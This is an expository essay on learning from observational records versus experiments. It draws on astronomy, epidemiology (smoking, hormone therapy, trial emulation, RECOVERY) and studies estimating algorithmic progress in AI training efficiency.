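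Astronomy also depends on experiments done on Earth. Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen heated chemical elements and recorded the pattern of colours, or spectrum, that each one gave off. Astronomers could then recognise the same elements in the Sun. They also use laboratory measurements of these patterns to tell how far a supernova's light has shifted. Physicists measure nuclear reactions in the laboratory to help calculate how stars produce energy. Sometimes observation comes first, as when astronomers saw signs of helium in sunlight in 1868, 27 years before chemists isolated it on Earth. But without laboratory physics, astronomers could have recorded spectra but not interpreted most of them.

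### Machines that study orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether machine learning could find the law of gravitation from orbits alone. The researchers trained a neural network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. To predict the bodies' accelerations, the network learned a force between each pair of bodies and a mass for each body. A second program then tested over 100 million formulas to find a simple one that matched the learned force, and found Newton's law. The estimated masses were off by about 9% on average, and by 1.6% after the researchers replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again.

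The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect others. A planet's mass cancels out of the calculation of its acceleration, so astronomers can learn almost nothing about its mass from its orbit. They have to observe its pull on something else.

Lemos and colleagues also built a good deal of physics into the network, including Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, and his third, which makes the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They also made the network treat all directions in space alike, and they say that they couldn't have recovered the law without such assumptions. Even the data contained some physics, because NASA calculates these trajectories by taking equations that already include gravity and fitting them to observations. The program therefore did less than Newton did, but the study shows that a program can find a missing law when people supply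 the right framework.

Vafa and colleagues gave their model much less information. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, without telling it about forces, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different false law in each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the mass of one body and not on distance. When they used a model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, they found the correct law every time.

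Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could see:

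| Past positions visible | Accuracy of force information inside the model | Accuracy of ellipse information inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A score of 1 would mean the researchers could read the quantity perfectly from the model's internal activity. The model given 100 positions had in effect learned Kepler's ellipses, and the one given two had learned Newton's forces. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have rejected the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more, and they also had to know about force to look for it in the model.

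Kepler's ellipse is enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but predicting what will happen when a spacecraft fires its engine requires Newton's law of gravitation.

### Which conditions AI research shares

Like astronomers, AI laboratories can collect precise and plentiful records. They can log a model's loss at every step of training, along with the code, data and settings. Scaling laws also provide some of the regularity that astronomers find in orbits. When a training run departs from its predicted curve, the difference can reveal a cause that researchers had not accounted for, as a departure from a predicted orbit can in astronomy.

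The Sun's gravity dominates a planet's motion, but no single factor dominates AI training in the same way. The data, architecture and training method can all matter a lot, and their effects interact. Engineers also keep replacing the methods, so an old scaling curve may not apply to the next one, while Brahe's measurements of Mars still describe the same orbit. Precision also helps less when the effects are small. Kepler's discrepancy was four times Brahe's typical error, whereas the gain from a new training method may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

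When two explanations fit their records equally well, AI laboratories can train a small model to compare them, whereas astronomers may have to wait for an event such as an eclipse. Outside forecasters mostly have to rely on observation, as astronomers do, but they have fewer records, less precise measurements and no theory comparable to the law of gravitation.

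## Epidemiology, where observation can be checked against trials

Epidemiologists study what makes populations ill or healthy. Like astronomers, they often can't run the experiment they would like. It would be unethical, for example, to assign teenagers to smoke for 40 years. But researchers eventually test many medicines in randomised trials, and epidemiologists can check earlier observational studies against the results to measure how far to trust observation.

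### Smoking and lung cancer

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. To find out why, Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, asked 20 London hospitals to notify them of cancer patients. Interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer about their smoking. For each of them they also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and similar age and usually in the same hospital. The results for men were:

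| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| 649 men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| 649 men without cancer | 622 | 27 |

These figures show how the odds of being a smoker differ between the two groups, but not what share of smokers get lung cancer, because Doll and Hill chose how many people with the disease to interview. There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer and 23 among the others, an odds ratio of 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk. The estimate is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 59.

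The interviewers usually knew who was thought to have cancer and might have pressed those patients harder. Doll and Hill could check this because 209 patients the interviewers believed had lung cancer turned out not to have it. These patients' smoking habits were like those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' beliefs can't explain the result. The risk also rose with the number of cigarettes, from about 6 times that of non-smokers at three a day to 49 times at 35 a day, although Doll and Hill called these estimates speculative. But patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who didn't, which didn't fit the other results.

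Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, counts five such studies in nine months of 1950. Doll and Hill acknowledged that a common cause could produce the association, but they couldn't think of one that would lead people to smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later.

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish randomised experiments, suggested that the same genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he accepted that the early evidence justified further investigation, but complained that later researchers had mostly repeated the same kind of observation, which couldn't rule out a hidden trait of this kind.

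Some later studies removed other doubts. Doll and Hill surveyed British doctors about their smoking and then tracked who died, so illness couldn't influence what the doctors remembered. They published the first results in *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (1954). According to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, the study included 40,701 doctors and lasted 50 years. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, cited yearly lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. People who gave up smoking also had a lower risk than those who continued. But a gene that influenced how much people smoked and whether they could stop might have produced all these patterns.

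### How strong the hidden trait would have to be

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered Fisher in 1959 in *Smoking and lung cancer*, which a journal reprinted in 2009. They asked how strong his hidden trait would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *g*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have the trait, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

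(1 + *p*₁(*g* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*g* − 1)).

This ratio can't exceed either *g* or *p*₁/*p*₀. So if smokers have nine times the risk, the trait must multiply the risk by at least nine and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. In practice its effect must be even larger. If 5% of non-smokers and 90% of smokers have the trait, it must multiply the risk by about 19. If 12% of non-smokers have it, it can't explain the ninefold risk, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it.

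Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended this argument to hidden factors of any kind. If a factor is *a* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by *g*, the largest ratio it can create is

*ag* / (*a* + *g* − 1).

For a simple trait, setting *p*₁ to 1 in the earlier formula gives the same result. The *E-value* is the strength that both links would need if they were equally strong. Setting *a* and *g* equal and solving for an observed relative risk RR gives

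E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

| Observed relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 17.5 |

For a ninefold risk, the formula gives 9 + √72, or about 17.5. It would be hard to overlook a trait that was 17.5 times as common among smokers and multiplied their risk of cancer by 17.5. For a 1.3-fold risk, both factors need only be about 1.9, and income, diet or exercise might easily be that strong. Unmeasured confounding is therefore more likely to explain away a small effect than a large one.

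In the earlier invented example of a useless training method, 62% of adopters and 38% of non-adopters succeeded, a ratio of 1.63 with an E-value of 2.6. Large laboratories were four times as common among adopters as among non-adopters, and they succeeded 2.3 times as often as small ones. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, a factor this strong can create a ratio of up to 1.75, so laboratory size was strong enough to explain the whole difference.

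*The impossible confounder*, a paper on the effectiveness of covid-19 vaccines, uses a weaker test, which requires only that the two strengths multiplied together reach the observed ratio. A hidden factor with two threefold links would pass this test for a ninefold risk, although by the stricter formula it could create a ratio of at most 1.8. The test therefore made it easier than necessary for a hidden factor to explain away the vaccines' benefit.

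An E-value doesn't show how likely it is that a confounder strong enough to explain away the result exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating that probability, but the analyst then has to quantify beliefs about unmeasured confounders. The E-value also covers only confounding, not other sources of error.

Fisher's genetic explanation also fit poorly with the rapid rise in lung cancer, because a population's genes hardly change in a few decades. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, scientists rejected his hypothesis in the 1950s for this reason. Doll and Hill had called such trends no more than suggestive. The rise was strong evidence against a purely genetic cause, though only weak evidence against smoking, since cars and tarred roads had spread over the same period. A study of pairs of identical twins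 in which only one twin smoked found more lung cancer among the smokers, but it didn't appear until 1996.

By 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General had 25 interview studies of smoking, with a combined odds ratio of 5.4, and seven studies that followed people over time, with a combined mortality ratio of 10.8, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Scientists had also experimented on animals, so the case against smoking was not purely observational, but it didn't need a randomised trial.

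### Hormone therapy and the heart

Observational studies were badly wrong about hormone therapy. Doctors prescribed it to millions of women after menopause, partly because studies such as the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running survey of American nurses, suggested that it protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined many such studies, in which women who took oestrogen with progestin had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than other women (95% confidence interval 16% to 47%). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial with over 16,000 women, reported that the same combination raised the risk by 29% (interval 2% to 63%).

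Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, because women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier. To calculate an E-value for a protective effect, one first inverts the ratio. One divided by 0.66 is about 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.4. Moderately strong hidden factors could therefore have explained the apparent benefit.

But much of the disagreement had a different cause. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the observational studies started with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period in which the risk is higher. The following invented figures show the problem:

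| Year after starting | Heart attacks per 1,000 women with hormones | Heart attacks per 1,000 women without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 20 |

A trial that follows women from the first pill finds 24 heart attacks among those taking hormones and 20 in the comparison group, an increase of a fifth. A study that enrols women at the start of their fourth year finds 6 and 8, a reduction of a quarter. Measuring income and health perfectly wouldn't correct this error. The lower rate among hormone users in later years may not be a benefit of the hormones, because the most vulnerable women may already have had their heart attacks.

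In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study by comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't. The estimated risk was now higher soon after starting, as in the trial. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement.

Hernán and colleagues got much closer to the truth using existing records, which supports the case for observational data. A better analyst might have done so before the trial. But epidemiologists had studied the question for years and came to this explanation after the trial contradicted them. An automated researcher that relies on old logs could make a similar mistake, and without experiments might have no reason to look for it.

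### Copying the trial one would have run

Hernán and others developed this approach into a general method called *target trial emulation*. The analyst describes the randomised trial that would answer the question, then copies each part of it as closely as the records allow.

| Part of the trial | Trial of hormone therapy | Copy made from records |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Women past menopause who don't take hormones | Women whose records show the same |
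| Treatments | Start hormones or a placebo | Start hormones or don't |
| Assignment | Chance decides | The analyst adjusts for differences between the groups |
| Start of counting | The day of assignment | The day a woman starts, or could have started |
| Outcome | Heart disease | Heart disease, as far as doctors recorded it |

*Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* reports that a common explanation for the hormone studies' failure is that their design didn't match any trial anyone could have run. The method helps analysts avoid that mistake, but they can still adjust only for recorded differences.

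Another common error is *immortal time bias*. Suppose an analyst calls a research project "AI-assisted" if its team ever used an AI agent. Projects cancelled in their first week leave little chance to use one, so most of them will count as unassisted. AI-assisted projects will then seem to last longer even if the agents are useless. An analyst who copied a trial would group projects by whether their teams were using an agent on a fixed date, and count only what happened afterwards. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies.

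Researchers who use observational data to emulate a trial don't always explain how they did it. Hansford (2023) reviewed 200 such studies and found that 43% left out at least one key item.

### How often the results agree

The largest planned test of this method is RCT-DUPLICATE. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the project's researchers used American insurance records to copy 32 drug trials. They matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each plan publicly before comparing the outcomes. In the examples below, a number under 1 means patients on the studied drug did better than the comparison group.

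| Trial | Result of the trial | Records before adjustment | Records after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment moved all four estimates towards the trial results, but not always far enough. The SAVOR-TIMI trial compared the drug with a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the researchers used patients on a much cheaper class of drugs as the comparison group. They expected differences in wealth to distort the result, and insurance records don't measure wealth well. Patients entering the IMPACT trial had to stop their usual medicine, which can cause flare-ups and is unusual in ordinary care. The observational copy of IMPACT therefore partly answered a different question, and confounding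 may also have contributed to the difference in results.

Across all the pairs, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would mean that they lay exactly on a straight line. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. In a later analysis, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, three design differences accounted for much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, patients stopping their usual medicine, and drugs that took a long time to work.

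These results are encouraging, but they come from favourable cases. The researchers chose trials they expected to be able to copy, and they decided which copies were "close" after seeing the results. Removing one or two unusual pairs could move the overall correlation as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.86. The researchers also predicted the results of two trials before those results were known, and both predictions agreed with the trials by every measure. But one trial had a confidence interval of 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

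Wang and colleagues examined a broader set of 106 pairs, each a trial and an observational copy of it, from 49 studies. The correlation between the paired results was only 0.58, rising to 0.83 for the 62 closest copies. On average, the copies gave almost the same result as the trials. But researchers made every copy after its trial had been published, and only 35% of the studies had a public plan. They may have been less likely to publish copies that disagreed with a known answer.

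Reviews of observational studies in general also find that they agree well with randomised trials on average. Anglemyer and colleagues compared the two in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Wang and colleagues report that the results of the two kinds of study differed by an average factor of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.22). Cochrane's 2024 update again found little or no difference on average.

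An average can hide large errors, though. If one study estimates twice the true effect and another estimates half, their errors cancel out. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found no significant average difference between observational studies and trials across 29 reviews of medicines. But 43% of the individual comparisons met its definition of an extreme difference, and in 18% the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

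The fairest test uses observational studies published before anyone knew the trial's result. In 16 such comparisons, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Hemkens and colleagues, the observational studies tended to greatly overestimate how well treatments prevented death. These studies used routine health records and most weren't designed to imitate trials, so better methods might have given more accurate estimates. An automated researcher would study old logs because nobody had run the experiment, so it wouldn't know the experiment's result either.

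Trials aren't a perfect standard either. Wang and Schneeweiss point out that trials with almost identical designs have sometimes disagreed, and that when other researchers reanalysed published trials, 35% of the reanalyses reached a different conclusion. Some of the disagreement between observational studies and trials would therefore remain even if the observational studies had no confounding.

### Covid-19 and the RECOVERY trial

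The covid-19 pandemic is the closest medical parallel to fast-moving AI. Doctors had to choose treatments within weeks for a disease they had almost no records of. In March 2020 a French team reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the virus faster than others. The study was tiny and not randomized. The team also left out several treated patients who hadn't completed the course, including some who had gone into intensive care and one who had died.

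That same month, researchers at the University of Oxford started RECOVERY, a randomised trial in British hospitals. By early June they had reported that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths among hospital patients. Less than two weeks later they reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did reduce deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

Meanwhile, *The Lancet* had published an analysis of purported hospital records from around the world that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Observational data are supposed to save the time an experiment takes, but this analysis led the World Health Organization to briefly pause its trial of the drug. The journal retracted the paper within two weeks because the company that supplied the data wouldn't let independent reviewers see them. Wang and Schneeweiss cite the retraction as an example of the uneven quality of such research.

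In July an American hospital group reported that its patients on hydroxychloroquine had died much less often than those not given it. Critics noted that the patients on hydroxychloroquine had also received steroids more than twice as often. The RECOVERY trial, which had also tested hydroxychloroquine, had just shown that a steroid could save lives, so steroid use was a likely confounder.

Not all observational research on covid-19 was this poor. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of observational studies of treatments agreed with the combined results of randomised trials. But a doctor in April 2020 couldn't know which studies would be in the other 22%.

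RECOVERY was fast because it was simple and very large. Staff collected little more than the essential information, and the main outcome, death within 28 days, was easy to count. The trial had to be large because the effects were modest. If a treatment lowers the death rate from 25% to 22%, a trial needs about 3,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several treatments can share one comparison group, so testing four takes five groups instead of eight. An AI laboratory can similarly save compute by comparing many changes with the same unchanged model.

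An experiment can therefore be quicker than waiting for observational studies to agree, if the outcome comes soon and researchers can recruit enough cases. A trial like RECOVERY could not have measured the effect of smoking in three months, because the harm takes much longer to appear. In AI, a short training run is more like RECOVERY, while judging whether a research direction was worthwhile is more like studying smoking.

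### What this means for AI records

The effect Doll and Hill found was so large that most hidden confounders could not explain it. The same may be true of some advances in AI. If an architecture lets a model reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a slightly better choice of data is unlikely to explain the difference. But it could explain an efficiency gain of only a few per cent, which is all that many changes produce.

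AI laboratories' training logs are better records than the patients' memories that Doll and Hill relied on or the insurance claims in RCT-DUPLICATE. However, logs may not show why researchers chose the settings they did. Doctors give medicines to the patients they think need them, and epidemiologists call the resulting bias *confounding by indication*. Managers similarly give chips to the ideas they think will work, and if those managers are good at recognising promising ideas, an analyst will overestimate what the extra chips achieved. An automated researcher could record its reasons for each choice, which would help later analysts correct for this bias.

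Outsiders also work from a biased sample, because laboratories publish mostly what succeeded. A study of a medicine would have the same problem if it included only the patients who recovered.

The treatment also has to stay the same. Doll and Hill could follow doctors for 50 years because a cigarette remained a broadly similar product. AI assistants change every few months, so an analyst who combines a year of records averages the effects of several treatments. Randomised trials of AI assistance have this problem too, but researchers running a trial at least record which model each person used.

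In most studies of medicines, treating one patient doesn't affect the others. AI laboratories, however, copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. If one laboratory's discovery also helps its rivals, comparing the laboratories will underestimate its value. The same can happen between teams within a laboratory, even in a randomised trial.

AI laboratories could test their own observational methods as RCT-DUPLICATE did. An analyst would use old logs to predict the results of, say, 30 ablations, and register the predictions before anyone ran the ablations. If the predictions were reliable for one kind of change, such as small adjustments to the data, researchers could skip many experiments of that kind and use the compute to test the kinds of change for which the predictions had been unreliable. They would need to repeat the test whenever methods changed.

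## Measuring algorithmic progress from published records and by experiment

AI researchers have used both methods to estimate how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same capability. One team worked from published results, and another rebuilt old models and trained them again. Their initial estimates of the total reduction over roughly the same decade differed by a factor of almost 300.

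### 231 models and one equation

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 400 language models from around 200 papers, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each model had a score on at least one of three standard collections of text. For 231 of them, the team could also find the date, the amount of training text and the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They fitted these records to the equation

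*L* = *A*e⁻ᵃᵗ / *N*ᵅ + *B*e⁻ᵇᵗ / *D*ᵝ.

Here *L* is the model's loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text and *t* the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants. The first term is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little text. The formula is an ordinary scaling law with two added factors, e⁻ᵃᵗ and e⁻ᵇᵗ, which let both errors shrink at a steady rate each year even if models don't grow.

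To convert this into a saving in compute, the team compared the effect of a year of progress with the effect of doubling compute. In a hypothetical example, doubling compute lowers the loss by 4%, and a year of better software lowers it by 6% at the same compute. The year of progress is then equivalent to about 1.5 doublings, or 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much compute.

With the real data, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a roughly threefold reduction each year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction. Ho and colleagues warned that their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold reduction.

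The records partly avoid the compute-or-recipe puzzle, because people kept training small models after large ones became possible. To fill in the combinations nobody trained, the equation relies on assumptions:

- Everyone's software is equally good at any given date.
- Software improves at a steady rate.
- An improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models.
- One equation describes both transformers and older architectures such as LSTMs.

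Anson Ho later criticised the first assumption himself in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI. He credits the objection to Parker Whitfill, who argued that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, which could make the estimate much too high or too low. The true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

To see how the error arises, suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and software actually becomes twice as efficient each year. An analyst compares laboratories within each year to estimate the effect of compute, then attributes the remaining improvement over time to software.

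| Recipe of a laboratory with twice the compute of its rival | Analyst's estimate of software progress |
|---|---|
| Equally efficient | 2-fold a year (correct) |
| 19% more efficient | 1.3-fold a year |
| 16% less efficient | 4-fold a year |

If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best recipes, the analyst gives compute some of the credit that belongs to the recipes. If laboratories with weak recipes make up for them with more compute, the analyst gives compute too little credit. The analyst can't tell from the models' sizes and dates which is happening.

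### Rebuilding the old models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold saving came from. They swapped the modern components of a small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Saving of compute compared with the older one |
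|---|---|
| Normalisation before attention instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying these savings together, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, implies that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When the team compared the two directly, the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. The team suggests that an old component may do worse in a modern model than in the one it was designed for. Combining ablation results can therefore exaggerate progress, even when each ablation is accurate.

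The team used other papers to estimate the savings from some improvements it didn't test: twofold from mixture-of-experts models, threefold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. These estimates brought the total saving to 76-fold, 1/290 of the figure from published records.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for a transformer built in the early style. The following figures come from the team's fitted curves:

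| Operations used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 times as much |
| 10^16 | 14 times |
| 10^18 | 60 times |
| 10^20 | 280 times |
| 10^22 | 1,300 times |

Only the first two rows are close to sizes the team trained. The rest assume that the curves continue.

The other change that depended on scale was a better division of compute between parameters and training text. Researchers had been making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind published a better ratio. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from existing scaling laws that this reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold at the size of the largest models of 2023. Including both changes, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

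Cunningham and colleagues summarise this research as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The lower rate is equivalent to a 76-fold saving over 11 years. The rates differ because frontier laboratories kept making their models larger, so an existing invention such as the transformer saved them a larger multiple each year. Someone who trained only small models got the transformer's benefit only once. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only 20-fold at 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of better chips.

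However, the small-scale rate may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold saving for matching GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, even though GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. Either small models have improved faster in recent years or the ablations left out something important.

### Which method corrected which

If Gundlach and colleagues had run only the ablations, they might have concluded that the 22,000-fold figure was badly wrong. But because the gap between that figure and the ablation results was so large, they also ran the scaling experiments, which reduced it to a factor of 6.5. The team had run all the ablations at one small size, and the comparison with the records revealed this weakness.

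The scaling experiments corrected earlier interpretations of the records. Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their equation in which the benefit of scale could change, and these fitted almost as well as the version they chose. The records therefore couldn't show whether many inventions had each saved a fixed proportion of compute or a few had saved a larger proportion as scale increased. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 46). Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the change from LSTM to early transformer cut it 352-fold for the largest models of 2023. An equation that gives the transformer one fixed benefit would count much of its growing advantage as general progress over time.

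Experiments and records have also given different estimates of progress in image recognition. In a study cited by Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown reimplemented published models and found that matching a leading 2012 system took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means the compute needed halved about every 15 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to records and found that it halved every nine months. The experiment measured progress towards one level of performance, which later models could reach with little compute, so scale may explain some of this difference too.

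The experiments don't rule out the 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes of the LSTM and transformer curves by up to 25% in either direction, keeping the results at 10^16 operations fixed, and got totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but have hardly tried with large LSTMs. With the same effort, they might find settings that make LSTMs scale better. Holding the data and compute fixed doesn't remove this problem, because nobody knows the best settings for LSTMs.

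Even a perfect measurement of algorithmic progress would depend on the baseline used for comparison. If a laboratory trained larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing its methods, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but remain constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

These experiments took little time. The final runs needed three days on eight V100 chips, which date from 2017. The team was short of compute, so it had to extrapolate from small models to ones needing about 100,000 times as much.

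### What 3.5-fold and tenfold a year count

All the rates so far mainly concern *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Laboratories then use *post-training* to teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. A rate for the whole process should count the benefits and the compute of both stages.

Cunningham and colleagues attribute an estimate of 3.5-fold a year for the whole process to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). Epoch AI lists the same work at threefold, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 40, and says it mostly reflects pre-training. Both descriptions are partly true. The estimate includes some gains from post-training, but laboratories publish little about how much compute that stage uses. If an analyst counts the higher scores but not the extra compute, the gain will look like better software even if it came from more compute.

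The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess in his Epoch AI essay, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It covers all training compute, including post-training. He based it on several studies and examples rather than calculating it from one dataset, and says his estimate might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Improvement a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold | Pre-training, from published losses |
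| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Pre-training at the frontier up to 2023, mostly extrapolated from small experiments |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold or 3.5-fold | Pre-training and some effects of post-training |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | All training, including post-training |

Some of the evidence for high rates of algorithmic progress comes from a simpler method. Analysts pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute they used fell. With only a few models, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a fivefold saving every month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year.

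*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree, with the required resources halving every six to eight months. They are Ho and colleagues' result, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But a trend in prices isn't the same as a trend in training compute, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements of one quantity would be. Forecasters also use these rates to calculate the returns to research, and the result depends heavily on whether they choose threefold or tenfold.

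### Better data or better algorithms?

Ho at first found his own estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain per year hard to believe. It implies that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models use fairly similar algorithms. Scale-dependence could explain part of this discrepancy, and better training data much of the rest.

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data account for most algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's summary of his case, laboratories used to train on lightly filtered web text, but they now filter it heavily, add text written by other models for the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.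 He still finds it hard to separate the effects of algorithms and data there, since reinforcement learning began to work partly because models had learned enough from their data to earn some rewards.

Published records can't show whether a new model needs half as much text as an old one because its makers found better text or because they found an algorithm that learns more from each sentence. Both appear in the equation as a fall in the same term. Each year's models also tend to combine that year's algorithms with that year's data, so the two have improved together. Ho reports that when he and his colleagues tried to separate savings in data from savings in parameters, small changes to how they fitted the equation could change which was larger, though the total was much more stable.

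Some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from distillation, in which laboratories train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated and took about 3% as much compute to train. But records of the small model usually leave out the compute used to train the large one, so they overstate the reduction.

An experimenter can separate the effects of data and algorithms by combining old algorithms with new data and new algorithms with old data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did this for 2019 to 2025. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year and trained all 49 combinations from scratch at one compute budget, and some at other budgets, up to 10^19 operations. The models' losses weren't comparable because the training texts differed, so they tested every model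 on the same ten fairly easy question sets.

At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12-fold saving and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much, the ratio of those two numbers. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the combined saving.

The two kinds of improvement also overlap. If they were independent, their 12-fold and 3.7-fold compute savings would multiply to 44-fold over six years, but Patel and Han found that changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. The 12-fold and 3.7-fold figures therefore can't both be shares of the same total. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget, but the effects can add up this way in test scores even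 if the compute savings overlap.

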